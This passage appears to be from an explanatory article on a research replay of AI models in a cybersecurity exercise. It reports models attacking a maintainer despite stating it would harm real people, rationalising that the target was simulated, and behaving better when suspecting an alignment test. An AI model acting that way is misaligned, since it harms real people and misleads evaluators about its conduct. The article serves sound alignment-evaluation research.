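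The replay is also an unusually clear example of models that match on one test and differ on another. When asked directly, seven models consistently said that the attack would harm real people. Six of them, including two from OpenAI, often attacked anyway, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. An evaluator who only asked questions would have found no difference between them. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions.

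All seven models also started from a summary of Mythos 5's work. The other six therefore took over a plan that already pointed towards an attack, which they might not have chosen themselves. The replay doesn't show how often they would attack if they did the whole exercise themselves.

Mythos 5's reasoning suggests why facts had so little effect. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file is no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid justifications like this one, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached the conclusion that allowed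 it to continue. In many other transcripts, models attacked without considering real-world harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacks involved explicit reasoning about it.

Opus 5.5's good record is also hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of its improvement over earlier Claude models may come from recognising that the replay could be an alignment test, since models that recognise this generally don't attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay's results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to draw confident conclusions, but they included it in a separate evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios.

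Some of the improvement in newer models may nevertheless be real. In a separate assessment of incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that biased reasoning of the kind Mythos 5 displayed had decreased across its models over time, and it offers some evidence that changes to training were responsible. But Anthropic had not detected misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty cybersecurity exercise that no model can solve without going out of scope.

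Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the test is a simulation. Mythos 5 said the same about real people, so a model's statement that nobody can be harmed is a poor reason to discount what it did. Good behaviour from a model that suspects an alignment test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused it.
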